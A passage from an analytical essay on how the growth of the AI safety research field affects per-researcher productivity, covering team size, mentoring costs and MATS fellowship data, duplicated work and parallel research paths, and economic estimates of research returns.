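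It may not hold elsewhere either. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the result comes largely from the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, and a later paper is more likely to cite something on a longer list. That raises B and R, so D falls towards zero whatever the paper contributed. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, D rose with team size.

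Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had already replied to an earlier criticism of this kind. Using a regression to hold the number of references and citations constant, they found that larger teams looked more disruptive when counting only the first five years of citations, but less disruptive over periods longer than ten years. They concluded that the work of small teams takes longer to catch on. But when Huang and Xie deleted references, larger teams scored higher over every period they tried, from two years to thirty. Whether larger teams look more or less disruptive seems to depend on how one corrects for the references, which is a reason to be wary of both results.

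Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, which calculates D for one reference at a time and takes the average. It rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it ranks Nobel-winning papers above ordinary ones much more reliably than the old index does. Both results may be partly because the measure gives higher scores to highly cited papers, since prize-winning papers and papers by large teams both tend to attract many citations. For example, suppose two papers share a reference, and 1,000 other papers cite that reference but neither of the two. If 900 papers cite the first paper without the reference and 100 cite both, while the numbers for the second paper are nine and one, then 90% of the papers citing each one ignore the reference. Yet the first paper scores 0.4 and the second 0.008. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

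Even if larger teams write better papers, their members may not be more productive. Wu and colleagues found that ten-person teams were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a paper in the top 5% for citations. But ten people who each write a paper alone have ten chances to reach the top 5%. The team produces more of these papers per person only if its members spend less than 15% as much time on the paper as a solo author would. A contributor who runs one analysis may well spend that little time, but the person who leads the project is very unlikely to.

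### Finding the right co-author

A larger field may help its researchers to find better partners, even if their teams stay the same size. Suppose a project needs a skill that a fraction s of researchers have. If skills are spread at random, the chance that at least one of N people has it is

1 − (1 − s)^N

| Size of field | Chance that someone has a 1-in-100 skill | Chance that someone has a 1-in-1,000 skill |
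|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 45% |

Growing from 50 people to 200 greatly helps anyone who needs the more common skill, but growing from 300 to 600, roughly the growth in technical AI safety between McAleese's two counts, makes almost no difference to them. The second increase still helps people who need the rarer skill a lot. So whether matching keeps improving depends on how unusual a partner people need. An interpretability researcher who wants a competent programmer stopped benefiting from growth long ago, while one who wants a programmer with a background in neuroscience and experience training very large models may still benefit from each new arrival.

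Growth makes it more likely that the field has a specialist with the right skill, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who may want each specialist's help. In a field of 200, about two people have the 1-in-100 skill and 198 others may want their help. In a field of 600, those numbers are about six and 594, so there are still 99 potential clients for each specialist.

*Efficiency and Stability in a Process of Teams Formation* (Boncinelli, Muscillo and Pin, 2021) models this shortage of time. Each person has a fixed amount of it and always gains by joining another project, but then has less effort to give to existing ones. The co-authors on those projects bear part of the loss but have no say in the decision. Boncinelli and colleagues saw signs of this among about 24,000 physicists with careers of at least 25 years. As their careers went on, the physicists worked with more people on a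 steady or slightly rising number of projects. Their papers and citations, divided by the number of authors, suggested that they were putting less into each project. There are other possible explanations, such as senior physicists having more administration to do. But the model gives a reason to expect people to take on more joint projects than is good for the field as a whole.

Researchers also need to find and work with the right person, and better communications may help with this more than having more people would. American universities joined BITNET, an early computer network that gave them e-mail, at different times in the 1980s. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008), in *Restructuring Research*, used its connection records and the papers in seven leading engineering journals to show that universities collaborated more with each other after joining. Middle-ranked universities gained most, largely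 by working more with top-ranked ones, and the effect was greatest for pairs of universities in the same place.

E-mail may have helped people continue projects they had started face to face more than it helped distant strangers collaborate. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that by making communication easier (lowering k, in Becker and Murphy's terms), BITNET let universities specialise in different parts of a project.

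The new collaborations also seem to have led to more patents. In *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) found that inventors with links to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, and that most of the increase came from inventors who had not patented together before. They report no such increase for company inventors without university links, which makes a general boom in patenting a less likely explanation.

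BITNET did all this without adding researchers. It enlarged the effective community, the set of people whose work a researcher actually reads, uses or discusses. This is good evidence that access to more potential partners raises output. But people in AI safety already have e-mail, video calls and public forums, so the remaining gain has to come from new people or from better ways of finding the ones who are already there.

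Better matching may also help some researchers much more than others. Agrawal and colleagues studied evolutionary biology from 1980 to 2008. The most productive fifth of departments wrote 60% of the papers in 1980 but only 50% in 2000, so research was spreading to more places. Yet output became more concentrated among individual scientists. They suggest that star scientists know more potential partners, perhaps because they have more former students, and so gain most when it gets easier to collaborate at a distance. The evidence is descriptive, but if this explanation is right, average output per researcher could rise in a growing field while the typical researcher's output changed little.

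### Tools built once

Some research work takes the same effort however many people benefit from it. If a tool takes a fixed amount of work F to build and N people use it, the work spent per user is F/N. The same goes for a dataset or a conference.

AI safety has several tools of this sort. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models. It includes code for tasks that nearly every test needs, such as putting questions to a model and scoring the answers. TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, lets researchers record and change the numbers inside a language model while it runs. Without such tools, each group would have to write its own similar code.

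Suppose a tool takes four person-years to build and saves each user three months. With 16 users, the total time saved equals the time spent building it. If the building time is divided equally among users, the net saving is about eight weeks each with 40 users and about twelve and a half weeks each with 400. Going from 400 users to 800 adds less than two days each. The net saving per user can never exceed three months, and it may level off below that if each user also takes up some of the maintainers' time, because that time per user doesn't shrink as the number of users grows.

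So the gain from any one tool levels off quite early, but a larger field can justify building tools that a smaller one can't. Suppose another tool takes four person-years to build and saves each user only a week. It needs 208 users to save as much time as it took to build, so it isn't worth building in a field of 100. In a field of 600, it saves a net two thirds of a week or so per person. As a field grows, more of these modest tools become worth building, and output per head can keep rising after the gains from the first tools have levelled off. It probably rises more and more slowly, since people tend to build the most useful tools first.

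This assumes that somebody will pay for the tools. A laboratory with ten people who could use the first tool would spend four years of work building it and save only two and a half, even if hundreds of people elsewhere would also benefit. A government institute or a charitable funder can count the benefit to those other people. A tool may therefore go unbuilt for years after the field is large enough to justify it, and the same number of researchers could be more or less productive depending on who funds them.

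A tool's users needn't belong to the field, either. Safety researchers rely heavily on PyTorch, a general library for building and training neural networks, which has far more users than AI safety has researchers. Doubling the number of safety researchers would therefore make almost no difference to PyTorch's cost per user. The field's own size matters mainly for tools that few outsiders want. It probably matters more for interpretability software than for Inspect, which is used to test language models, because anyone who sells or buys a model has some reason to test it.

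A larger field spreads the work of building an open-source tool over more users, and those users can also add to it. One group can write a test in Inspect and publish it for others to run, or find an error in TransformerLens and correct it for everyone. If each user adds something, a field of 600 has twice as much to draw on as a field of 300. This gain continues even after the original tool has saved as much work as it took to build. It too should weaken as the field grows, because the tenth test of a model's ability to write malicious code is less useful than the first, and someone has to check that each new test works.

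Journals also specialise as a field grows. Becker and Murphy note that the first three economics journals in the United States, founded between 1886 and 1911, covered the whole subject, while most of the many later ones were specialised. A journal or workshop on a narrow topic needs enough authors, reviewers and readers to be worth running, and only a larger field has them. Its readers spend less time on papers that don't concern them, but they also see less of what the rest of the field is doing, which makes it harder to coordinate with.

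## Recruiting and training newcomers

A newcomer who writes a useful tool or has a rare skill can help the whole field, but somebody first has to interest them in AI safety and train them. In 2020, Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed the field's research each year for donors, described recruitment as a by-product of the research. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attracts people who want to help, enjoy hard puzzles or think they could make progress. Solving some of these problems earns the field credibility and prestige, which attracts more people. The newcomers then find and solve further problems, and the cycle repeats. Alex Flint objected in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* that adding researchers would by default make deep work harder.

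Suppose each researcher solves y problems a year, and each solved problem attracts k new researchers. A field of N researchers then gains kyN members a year, a growth rate of ky. If everyone solves one problem a year and every five solutions attract one recruit, the field grows by 20% a year and doubles in about four years. Each researcher still solves only one problem a year, so Larks's loop can keep a field growing without any network effect.

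If β is above 1, y rises as the field grows, so recruitment speeds up. If β is below 1, y falls and the growth rate falls with it, but the field still grows. Because the field can grow in all of these cases, the growth of AI safety isn't evidence that researchers are becoming more productive.

Recruiting newcomers raises output per researcher only if they become better than the people who recruited them or make those people more productive. The field also has to find good problems as fast as its members can solve them. Larks was not sure that growth was bringing in good work. In a passage Flint quotes, Larks complained of a considerable amount of low-quality research, such as papers that essentially propose that machine learning should learn ethics, and thought peer review was extremely bad at dealing with it.

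### What a newcomer costs

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Programmers now call this Brooks's law. One reason for it is that newcomers have to learn about the project from the people who would otherwise be finishing it. New researchers also take up their colleagues' time, because they need someone to suggest a project, explain why the obvious approach has already failed and read their first drafts.

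Suppose a mentor gives up 20% of a year's work to train a newcomer, who produces nothing during the training and then works at half the mentor's rate. The newcomer repays the cost after 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of a year, or about five months. A newcomer who leaves for another field as soon as the training ends never repays it. If half of all newcomers do this, the others have to repay the cost of training two people each, which takes 0.8 of a year. In general, the time needed is

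m / (qr)

where m is the mentor's lost time, q is the fraction of newcomers who stay and r is their output as a fraction of the mentor's.

After those five months, total output is higher than it would have been without the newcomer. Output per person is still lower, because a mentor who produces 1 and a newcomer who produces 0.5 average 0.75. The average recovers only if the newcomer eventually works at the mentor's rate or adds enough to other people's output to make up the difference.

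Choosing whom to train also takes work. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), the largest AI safety research fellowship, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned page of statistics, a language model did the early screening and scoring, and mentors' teams reviewed the 804 applicants who reached the next stage. The teams invited 519 to a test or interview, about four for each of the 126 offers. Organisations that repeat this process separately often look for similar skills, so *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, proposes that they recruit jointly.

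### Why the average falls first

The faster a field grows, the larger the share of its members who are still learning. If it grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves, newcomers in their first year make up g/(1+g) of it. Suppose each newcomer produces nothing in that year and takes up 20% of an experienced researcher's time, but is as productive as anyone else from the second year on. Having a newcomer instead of another experienced researcher then lowers the field's output that year by 1.2 years of an experienced researcher's work.

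| Growth a year | Share of members in their first year | Output per head (no growth = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 21% | 17% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.40 |

The second row uses the growth rate McAleese fitted to his technical headcounts. The assumptions are pessimistic, since many people who join AI safety can already do research, but milder assumptions would give the same pattern.

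Suppose there is also a positive network effect, with a β of 1.2 for experienced researchers, and a field of constant size begins to grow by 21% a year. The network effect raises output per head by about 4% a year, but in the first year the beginners lower it by 21%. Output per head takes about six years to return to its starting level, by which time the field has more than tripled. Someone who measured it after three years would correctly conclude that growth had made researchers less productive so far, but would be wrong to expect the same over the next ten years.

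The opposite mistake can occur when a field stops growing. Its last beginners finish their training and its mentors return to their own work, so output per head rises even if β is exactly 1.

Mentors' time also limits how fast a field can grow. Suppose each mentor can train one newcomer a year, and a quarter of newcomers become mentors four years after they start. The number of mentors then grows by about 16% a year, and the intake can't grow faster than that for long. If half of newcomers became mentors after four years, the rate would be about 25%. If a quarter became mentors after two years, it would be about 21%. The field's growth therefore depends heavily on training people who can train others, though this doesn't by itself make anyone's research more productive.

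### What the programmes report

MATS grew from 63 participants and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24 to about 120 participants and 100 mentors per cohort by summer 2026, so the number of participants per mentor fell from about three to just over one. The winter 2024–25 cohort had only 77 participants because MATS couldn't add as many mentors and participants as it had hoped. MATS says it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021.

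Demand for places has grown too. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another unsigned page, gives 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, two years later, with dips in between. In a discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, when it accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage. The 126 offers in summer 2026 were 5.7% of applications, but Kidd's figures may count applicants differently, so it is unclear whether entry became easier or harder after 2025. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London and has 129 alumni from seven cohorts, typically accepts around 3% of applicants.

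A low acceptance rate could mean that mentors are scarce, or that many applicants aren't ready. Mentor applications to MATS have been growing faster than fellowship applications, and Kidd reported that MATS accepted only 27% of would-be mentors for its winter 2026 programme. Plenty of people seem willing to mentor, but there may well be a shortage of people the selection committee thinks would do it well, or of money and space for them to work with more fellows.

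Programmes can also save their mentors' time. Since the winter of 2022–23, MATS has employed staff to help participants individually with research strategy and with whatever is holding them up. Pivotal gives each fellow weekly meetings with both a research manager and a mentor. If such help halved the time the mentor spent in the earlier example, the newcomer would make up for that time in 0.2 of a year. Programmes have to pay the managers, but people who can help a beginner plan a project are probably easier to find than people who can set a research direction.

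About 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, according to Kidd, and 10% have founded organisations or teams in the field. If we use this 80% as q, the example breaks even after half a year instead of 0.4 years. However, the 80% is self-reported, and a programme that rejects more than 90% of applicants picks people who might have found work in AI safety anyway. The same selection problem applies to the good departments, whose members might have published just as much elsewhere.

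MATS surveyed its former participants in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, probably disproportionately from successful and enthusiastic alumni. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the field's output. A stronger CV or a reference may only decide which of two equally good candidates gets a job, though it can also help an employer avoid a bad choice.

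### What employers are short of

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they needed. It reports that many talented junior researchers are entering the field, but that technical organisations don't have enough senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can take on only a few before the quality of supervision suffers, even when there is money to pay more salaries. (Some large organisations had the capacity to supervise more people, but internal limits on headcount kept them from hiring.)

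Employers respond by hiring people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own projects. They rely heavily on references from people they trust, because a bad hire takes up supervision time they can't spare. This makes sense for each employer, but it means few of them train the people they will all want to hire in five years. Fellowships partly fill this gap by letting a mentor watch someone work for three months. Some interviewees thought this was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

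According to the interviews, most current demand is for people who can quickly run experiments on an established line of research, whom MATS calls Iterators. But a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI systems take over more of the day-to-day experiments. A field that recruits mainly Iterators may have too few good problems for its growing number of researchers to work on, which could affect Larks's loop.

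MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and MATS would benefit if funders concluded that the field needed more training. But the finding is somewhat more credible because it is not especially flattering to a programme that produces junior researchers. If it is right, an additional junior researcher may add much less than the average one until more senior people can supervise, and an additional good supervisor may add much more.

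### The case for founders

Kidd argues that the field undervalues people who start organisations and training programmes. Researchers get more status and often more pay, and the AI safety community has its roots among academics and technical workers who admire individual discoveries, so he thinks that people who might have been good founders do research or go elsewhere. He reports that applications from prospective fellows are growing 1.8-fold a year and those from mentors 2.2-fold, but the number of researchers at work only 1.25-fold. (MATS's counts of completed applications imply a slower rise, of about 37% a year from the sixth cohort to the tenth, though Kidd may have used a different period or definition.)

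He asks what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. Growth of 25% a year would make it about six times larger over that period. A tenfold increase needs 33% a year and a hundredfold increase needs 78%. He thinks founders and training programmes are the main constraint, because one founder can create places for many researchers.

Kidd declares a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and says he has less evidence than he would like for many of his claims. According to his public profile, he also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, advises Halcyon Futures and joined the board of Catalyze Impact in 2026. His post promotes all three organizations. MATS has since acted on his argument by moving to three cohorts a year and adding a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

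The case for founders depends on whether newcomers lack places or mentors. Suppose a senior researcher gives up a year of research to found a programme that makes room for ten newcomers. This adds 0.1 of a year to the senior research time spent on each newcomer, who then takes 0.6 of a year to make up for that time instead of 0.4. The extra time is a small loss if the ten could not otherwise have joined. If they still lack mentors, the founder has created ten places that nobody can use well, and may have removed a possible mentor from the field. One MATS mentor, replying to Kidd, could think of few successful AI safety organisations without at least one highly experienced co-founder, so new organisations may need the same people whom employers need as supervisors. Kidd replied that founding is best learned by doing, and that training or advocacy organisations don't always need founders with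 research skills.

Other readers doubted that founders multiply useful work. One argued that it is hard to get other people to work on the right problem, because they tend to switch to an easier one that doesn't help. Another spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping to recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. This person's clearest effect was on a participant who had shown little interest in AI safety and who, a few months later, left a job to make AI systems more capable at OpenAI. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on making AI more capable at leading AI companies.

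Kidd concedes that growth might lower the average quality of researchers, but expects the field to achieve more in total. This could easily be true even without a positive network effect.

### Committed beginners and skilled outsiders

Linda Linsefors, replying to Flint, distinguished two ways of adding AI safety researchers: helping people who already care about the problem gain the skills, and persuading skilled AI researchers to work on safety. The first group are usually students in effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible. They take longer to become useful, but Linsefors thought that if they lost sight of the real problem, a reminder would usually be enough. She thought much the same of skilled researchers who join and come to care about the problem. She worried about those who join because the subject is fashionable and interesting, since they might take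 over the field and change what it works on.

In the earlier example, the committed beginner took 20% of a mentor's year and made up for it in 0.4 of a year. Suppose a skilled outsider takes only 5% and then works at the mentor's full rate, but spends only part of the time on problems that matter for safety. Even if that part is just an eighth, the outsider makes up for the mentor's time as quickly as the beginner does (0.05/0.125 = 0.4). Training outsiders therefore looks well worth the mentor's time, but this calculation leaves out what happens when they become mentors. If they choose students who share their interests, the proportion of safety-relevant work may keep falling even if nobody leaves the field.

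Linsefors thought the field would need respectability anyway, and that some people who care about the problem might wait for it before joining. She therefore wanted to get as many committed people as possible into the field early, so they could influence its direction as it grew. She also thought ignoring beginners who were already trying to help would produce more noise than training them, because without support they would follow ordinary academic incentives.

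Some commenters on Kidd's post discussed the same risk. A reader who recruits for Lightcone Infrastructure, another organisation in the field, claimed that the typical MATS participant had got worse over the last few cohorts and that half of participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd thought the second claim was wrong. He said measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently improved, and that it was good for fellows to spend more time on experiments than on reading about strategy. Someone who attended the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had probably fallen slightly, although the fourth had more very weak participants. Another reader suggested that people who had cared about AI safety for years had mostly applied to the early cohorts, leaving a smaller proportion of them for later ones.

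The ratings are weak evidence for either side. In an unsigned analysis that appears to be partly machine-written, MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. Coding test scores, which Kidd also cited, helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Everything in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort, so a programme can't easily maintain quality just by choosing more carefully.

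The steady ratings are mildly encouraging, but different mentors gave them in different years, and more of those mentors now want people who can run experiments well. A mentor who wants a good engineer may give a high rating to the kind of person Linsefors was worried about.

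## Working in parallel: duplication and steps that must come in order

A newcomer can become as good as the people who trained them and still not bring the field much closer to its goal. They may spend two years on a result that another group already has, or get stuck until somebody has a new idea. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that researchers don't "stack" in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He meant that adding able people hardly shortens the search for a solution.

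Researchers stack, in Soares's sense, if four times as many highly skilled people finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Perfect stacking corresponds to β = 1 in the formula Y = cN^β, because four times as many people then get four times as much done each year. This is the case with no network effect. With a positive network effect, four times as many people would finish in less than a quarter of the time. Soares thought that alignment fell far short of even perfect stacking.

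In support, Soares said that everyone he had seen arrive with the vision and drive to change the field's prospects had set off in a new direction. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programmes did little or nothing to speed up one another. Such a person might find one or two colleagues who saw the problem the same way, and with their help and good operational support might go about twice as fast. Soares had tried a few ways of getting several people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed, though he acknowledged that somebody else might succeed.

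He attributed this to the number of possible approaches. Few people have an intuition that could guide them to a solution, and most can't make progress without one, so two people with such intuitions will rarely share the same one. He didn't think anybody was making a mistake. He wrote that fields often begin with individuals going off on their own and that later generations follow whoever found something good, but he worried about how long this takes.

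Soares illustrated this with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Recruiting a hundred more leaders would not speed up the solution, which would still arrive 30 years after the first leader began. He conceded that real approaches take different amounts of time, so extra people save at least a little time on average.

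### Four paths instead of one

The saving depends on how much the paths differ. Suppose several people start on the same day and work independently. The table gives the expected number of years until one of them succeeds.

| Time that each path takes | 1 path | 4 paths | 16 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Normally distributed, mean 30 and standard deviation 10 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
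| Exponentially distributed, mean 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 1.9 |

With the normal distribution, about two thirds of paths take between 20 and 40 years. The fastest of four takes about 20 years on average, roughly one standard deviation below the mean of 30. Four people therefore finish about 1.5 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a β of about 0.3. This speedup is considerably larger than in Soares's model and much smaller than with stacking.

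One commenter on Soares's post objected that, with the exponential distribution, four independent searches are exactly as fast as four people who stack perfectly. But this distribution assumes that a path is equally likely to succeed in any year, however long someone has followed it. A person would be no closer to the answer after 29 years of study than on their first day, and about one path in thirty would succeed within a year. That may be true of a search for a lucky trick, but not of research that builds on itself.

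Another commenter suggested a compromise, in which trying more paths helps but every path needs some minimum time. If each path takes a minimum of nine years plus an exponentially distributed wait averaging 21 years, a single path succeeds after 30 years on average. With four paths in parallel, the first success comes after a little over 14 years on average, and adding more paths can't bring that below nine.

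The table also overstates the benefit of parallel paths because it has them all start at the same time. In the normal case, a second path saves 5.6 years if it starts on the same day as the first, but only two if it starts ten years later. The table also treats the paths as unrelated. If half the variation in their length comes from a shared obstacle, such as not knowing how advanced AI systems will work, four paths take about 23 years instead of 20.

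### When most paths lead nowhere

Several readers thought Soares had the wrong picture of the search. They expected most current directions to fail, and thought nobody could tell which without trying them. If so, exploring in parallel is a form of stacking, because each additional researcher makes it more likely that at least one is pursuing a direction that works.

If each path has a 5% chance of working, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of n paths works is

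1 − 0.95^n

This is 40% for ten paths and 64% for twenty. The second ten add only 24 percentage points because a path adds nothing if another one would have worked anyway. Over this doubling, β is about 0.68. Each explorer adds less on average when there are twenty than when there are ten, even though they don't hinder one another.

Returns could fall more slowly if projects differ greatly in value and the field benefits only from the best one. One commenter simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few values are far larger than the rest, and found that the expected maximum grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws. If the chance of a project being worth more than x falls as 1/x^a, with a above 1, the expected value of the best of n projects grows roughly as n^(1/a). If a is 1.1, the exponent is 0.91, close to what the commenter found. If a is 2, the exponent is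 0.5, so quadrupling the number of projects only doubles the expected value of the best one. Because the exponent is always below 1, this too is an argument for stacking and not for a positive network effect.

A positive effect would need the explorers to help each other. One reader argued that they do, even when their programmes look unrelated. A newcomer to AI safety faces dozens of plausible questions, and looking into each takes time. If others have already written up what they found, the newcomer can read the results and start closer to a solution. Soares partly agreed, since he thought some solutions might be visible only to people who had grown up with the failures of an earlier generation. In his version, though, the benefit goes to people who arrive decades later, so it doesn't help if time is short.

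The readers also disagreed about how many people can start a new research direction. Soares thought very few could. One reader replied that most people the reader had talked to had some research intuition but believed they had to fit into someone else's idea of AI safety research to get paid. If that reader is right, a larger field could explore many more directions than Soares expected, provided that people spread out, which they may not.

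### Duplicated work

Researchers who choose their projects independently will sometimes choose the same one. This could happen, for example, if each picked at random from 100 equally interesting open questions.

| Researchers | Questions that somebody works on | Questions per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 87 | 0.43 |

With 100 questions to choose from, going from 50 researchers to 100 raises the number of questions covered by about 60%, and going from 100 to 200 raises it by less than 40%. The loss from duplication depends on the number of researchers per question, not on the size of the field. If 100 researchers had 200 questions to choose from, they would cover an average of 0.79 questions each, the same as 50 researchers with 100 questions. So duplication lowers output per researcher only when the number of researchers grows faster than the number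 of good questions.

The model's estimate of the waste is too high in some ways. Researchers can tell each other what they are working on, and when a second group gets the same answer as the first, people have more reason to believe it. The estimate is too low if some questions are much more attractive than others, or if people knowingly race to be first.

In AI safety, some duplication may come from habit. A commenter on Soares's post complained that people in the field prefer to invent their own versions of existing concepts because this is more fun and wins more approval on the forums. The commenter thought the field would have understood agents and predictive systems several years earlier if it had built on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work. Reviewers at academic journals discourage such reinvention by tending to reject papers that do it. If this habit causes much of the duplication,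 better reading habits would raise output per researcher even if the field stayed the same size.

### Steps that must come in order

Even researchers who never duplicate anything may have to wait for one another. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same is true of people. If a fraction s of the work must come in order and n people share the rest equally, they finish faster than one person by a factor of

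1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

| Share of the work that must come in order | Speed-up with 4 people | With 16 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The earlier compromise, with nine unavoidable years out of 30, gives four people the same speed-up as the 30% row because nine years is 30% of 30. The formula also shows why a single β can mislead. At any given size, β is the share of total time spent on work people can split. When 30% of the work must be done in order, β is 0.7 for one person but 0.37 for four, because four people finish the work they can split faster, while the ordered work takes just as long.

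This formula, Amdahl's law, assumes that everyone else sits idle while one person does the steps that must come in order. A field has many projects, so people can do other useful work in the meantime, and its total output may grow in proportion to its headcount even if one result arrives no sooner. Soares's argument is strongest if safety depends on one such result and there is a deadline.

It is hard to say how much alignment research must be done in order, and the amount probably varies with the kind of work. A writer on the same forums suggested a rule of thumb that work close to observing how present AI systems behave is easier to do in parallel, because many people can make observations at once, while work that needs a good theory is more serial. In the writer's worst case, theoretical work has to wait for a new generation raised on a half-finished version of the theory. A reader replied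 that fairly little current alignment work felt serial to them. If the rule is right, Soares's argument applies to only a small part of what a typical MATS fellow does. Theoretical work could still determine when the problem is solved, if it is indispensable.

### Duplication now and harder ideas later

Output per researcher can also fall because the easy discoveries come first. Economists who study long-run growth use a formula that separates this from duplication. Charles Jones (not the Jones who studied inventors' ages and teams) introduced it in 1995:

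dA/dt = δL^λA^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is what researchers add to it per year, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant.

λ, the parallelisation exponent, describes what happens when more people work at the same time with the same knowledge. If output means additions to A, λ is the same as β with knowledge held fixed, so a λ of 0.75 again means that doubling the number of researchers lowers output per head by 16%. φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if they leave only the harder ones.

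Suppose a field's headcount and its stock of knowledge both double in ten years, and output per head falls by 16%. Either a λ of 0.75 with a φ of 0 or a λ of 1 with a φ of −0.25 would produce this fall, but only the fall due to λ is a network effect. If half the researchers then left, the rest would become as productive as before in the first case, but would gain nothing in the second because the easy discoveries would still be gone.

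The best-known evidence that research is becoming less productive is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology or industry by the number of researchers working on it, adjusted for pay. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled at a steady pace, but keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They report that research effort rose substantially and productivity fell sharply everywhere they looked.

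In absolute terms, each chip researcher now adds more transistors than before. Density doubled about twenty times over that period, so the latest doubling added far more than the earliest, while research effort rose only 18-fold. With λ at 1, these figures imply a φ of about 0.8. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a φ of about −2.1. The difference comes partly from the units, since chip density doubles far more often than a whole economy's productivity. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) notes that it is often unclear whether to measure progress by some quantity, by its logarithm or by its exponential. AI safety has no agreed unit of progress, so even the sign of φ there could depend on the unit chosen.

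### What the estimates of λ are worth

Bloom and colleagues' estimate of φ assumes a λ of 1, meaning no duplication at all. They had to assume something, because steady growth reveals only a ratio. Dividing the formula by A gives the growth rate of knowledge as δL^λA^(φ−1). For this to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^(1−φ), which means that

growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ / (1 − φ)

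From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of about 0.27. Any pair of λ and φ with that ratio fits equally well.

In practice neither series grows perfectly steadily, so Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate the two numbers separately from the same data. Their estimate of λ was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which is compatible with severe duplication, no duplication, or a strong positive network effect. Research effort and productivity had risen together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that, for this purpose, 67 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations. The data didn't reliably show that research effort affected productivity at all. When Erdil and colleagues refitted their model to 100 simulated versions of history, six gave a negative λ, which would implausibly mean that more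 research slowed progress. They accept that there may be good reasons from other sources to think research matters, but argue that these data don't provide them.

Other studies find lower values. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and found an average of around 0.2 and some evidence of publication bias. At that value, doubling the number of researchers raises the field's output by 15% and lowers output per researcher by 43%. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from about 0.1 to 0.85, many of them from patents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which forecasts how fast technology would advance if AI systems did the research, assumes a λ of 0.75, taken from Bloom and colleagues.

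| Source | λ | φ | Where λ comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | −2.1 | assumed |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | −1.4 | assumed |
| Erdil and colleagues | 1.33 (standard error 0.82) | −4.4 (standard error 2.5) | fitted to Bloom and colleagues' data |
| Sequeira and Neves | about 0.2 | – | average of published estimates |

The average of 0.2 is probably too low, and so overstates duplication. When a government or company spends more on research, some of the money raises researchers' pay instead of hiring more of them, and the new hires may be less able than existing researchers. Both effects make research spending look less effective, although neither is duplication. Sequeira and Neves found higher values when studies measured research by labour, as we would expect if pay accounts for part of the gap. Errors in measuring research effort also tend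 to pull the estimates towards zero.

Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, narrow measures of research effort often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. Someone estimating λ for AI safety would therefore get a lower value by counting only people at dedicated organisations than by also counting academics whose work happens to be relevant.

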